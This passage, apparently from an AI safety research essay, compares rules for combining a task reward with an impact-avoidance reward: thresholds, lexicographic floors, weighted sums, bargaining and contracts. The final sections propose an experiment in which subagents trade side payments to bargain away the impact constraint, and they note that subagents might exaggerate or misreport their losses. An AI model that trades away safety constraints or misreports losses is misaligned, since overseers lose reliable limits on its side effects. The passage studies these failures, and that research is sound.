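The threshold rule was unaffected when the designer exaggerated the value of the task. It failed when the designer understated the impact, because leaving the doors open then counted as a loss of only 0.1, so it stayed above the floor. Caps on a subagent's losses have the same weakness.

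The weighted sum did as well as the other rules once the impact reward was large enough. Its poor scores therefore come from the exchange rate between the two rewards, and a designer who knew the right rate could use a weighted sum safely in these games. But with unbreakable bottles, multiplying the impact reward by 100 made the agents too cautious about mistakes they could easily have corrected, which lowered the threshold rule's score from 43.6 to 37.8 and SFELLA's to 39.4.

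These games are tiny, and the agents stored their estimates in tables instead of neural networks. The experiments also don't model subagents that exaggerate a loss or hold out for a better deal. The results are more useful for choosing a rule that limits losses than for predicting how subagents would bargain under it.

### Why floors are harder to learn

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of the next situation. A limit on total losses makes this calculation difficult, because whether another loss is acceptable depends on how much the agent has already lost. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the equation doesn't apply to the earlier threshold methods, which had no guarantees and sometimes failed to reach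 the goal. They propose fixes and a different training method.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for agents that put their objectives in strict order. The algorithms maximize one reward first and use the next only to choose among the policies that are best for the first. The paper proves that they find such a policy and shows that they can impose safety constraints. Putting safety first in a strict order has the same drawback as lexical priority for shutdown instructions, but a floor avoids it by ignoring small risks.

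Floors are also sensitive to errors in the agent's estimates. Suppose a plan has a true impact of −0.4 and the floor is −0.5. An error of 0.2 can make the agent reject the plan, however useful it is, while under a weighted sum the same error changes the plan's total by only 0.2. Vamplew and colleagues reported that such errors interfere with rules such as floors. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* also reports that they were critical to whether several variants of a standard learning algorithm settled on a stable policy.

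### Bargaining rules in training

Some researchers use bargaining rules to train larger models. In *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, Navon and colleagues (2022) treat the tasks of a single neural network as players bargaining over each change to its shared parameters. If the players don't agree, the parameters stay the same. The method looks for the change that maximizes the product of the tasks' gains, as in the Nash bargaining solution, so each small step should help every task. The training program calculates the bargain, so the tasks never make offers or payments.

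*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on the preferences of several groups of people. It maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied group rather than average satisfaction. In the reported tests, this improved results for minority groups without worsening them for the majority. If A, B and C used this rule to choose a single action, they would take R, because R gives each of them at least 1. But members have no veto under this rule, so one that is doing well can lose any amount if this helps the one that is doing worst.

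### Contracts and votes between AI agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let separate learning agents make binding contracts. One agent proposes payments of reward that depend on what the agents do, and the contract takes effect only if the others accept it. The paper proves that if the agents can see everything relevant and write detailed enough contracts, they maximize their total reward in equilibrium. In simulated games where selfish agents usually harm one another, agents earned more in total when they could make contracts.

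This is more encouraging than Jackson and Wilkie's finding that promises can undermine each other. In their model, each player makes promises without asking the other, whereas here every agent has to accept the contract. Side payments between subagents would work in a similar way. But the agents here each control their own actions and do as they like without a contract, so none has a veto over the others' actions that it could sell.

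In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) had several copies of a language model discuss questions and then decide by one of seven procedures. Voting worked better on reasoning tasks, and consensus worked slightly better on tasks that mainly test knowledge. More rounds of discussion before a vote made the results worse. All the copies were trying to find the right answer, so none stood to lose if the group decided against it. The experiment helps in choosing a procedure for pooling information, but we can learn little from it about groups whose members want different things.

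### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have put a committee with vetoes inside a single AI agent and compared its behavior with and without side payments. The Doors game would be a simple place to start. One subagent could receive the task reward and the other the impact reward, with standing still as the default.

If the subagents vote on each move and ignore what comes later, the impact subagent will veto opening a door, so the agent will take the corridor, for a hidden score of 41. If they vote on whole plans, the impact subagent will also accept a plan that opens the doors and closes them behind the agent, which raises the score to 43.

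Now suppose the subagents can pay each other and that a unit of reward is worth the same to both. If the doors are left open, the task subagent gains 2 units and the impact subagent loses 1. Both are better off if the task subagent pays the impact subagent between 1 and 2 units, so they will agree to leave the doors open, and the hidden score will fall to 25. The agents that Smith and colleagues trained with a weighted sum got the same score, because free bargaining over a shared currency also leads to the largest total reward.

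These predictions assume that the subagents find every profitable deal and report their losses honestly. An experiment with trained subagents could test both assumptions. A useful comparison would make the impact reward ten times larger. The impact subagent would then lose 10 if the doors were left open, and the task subagent would gain only 2, so no honest deal would be possible.
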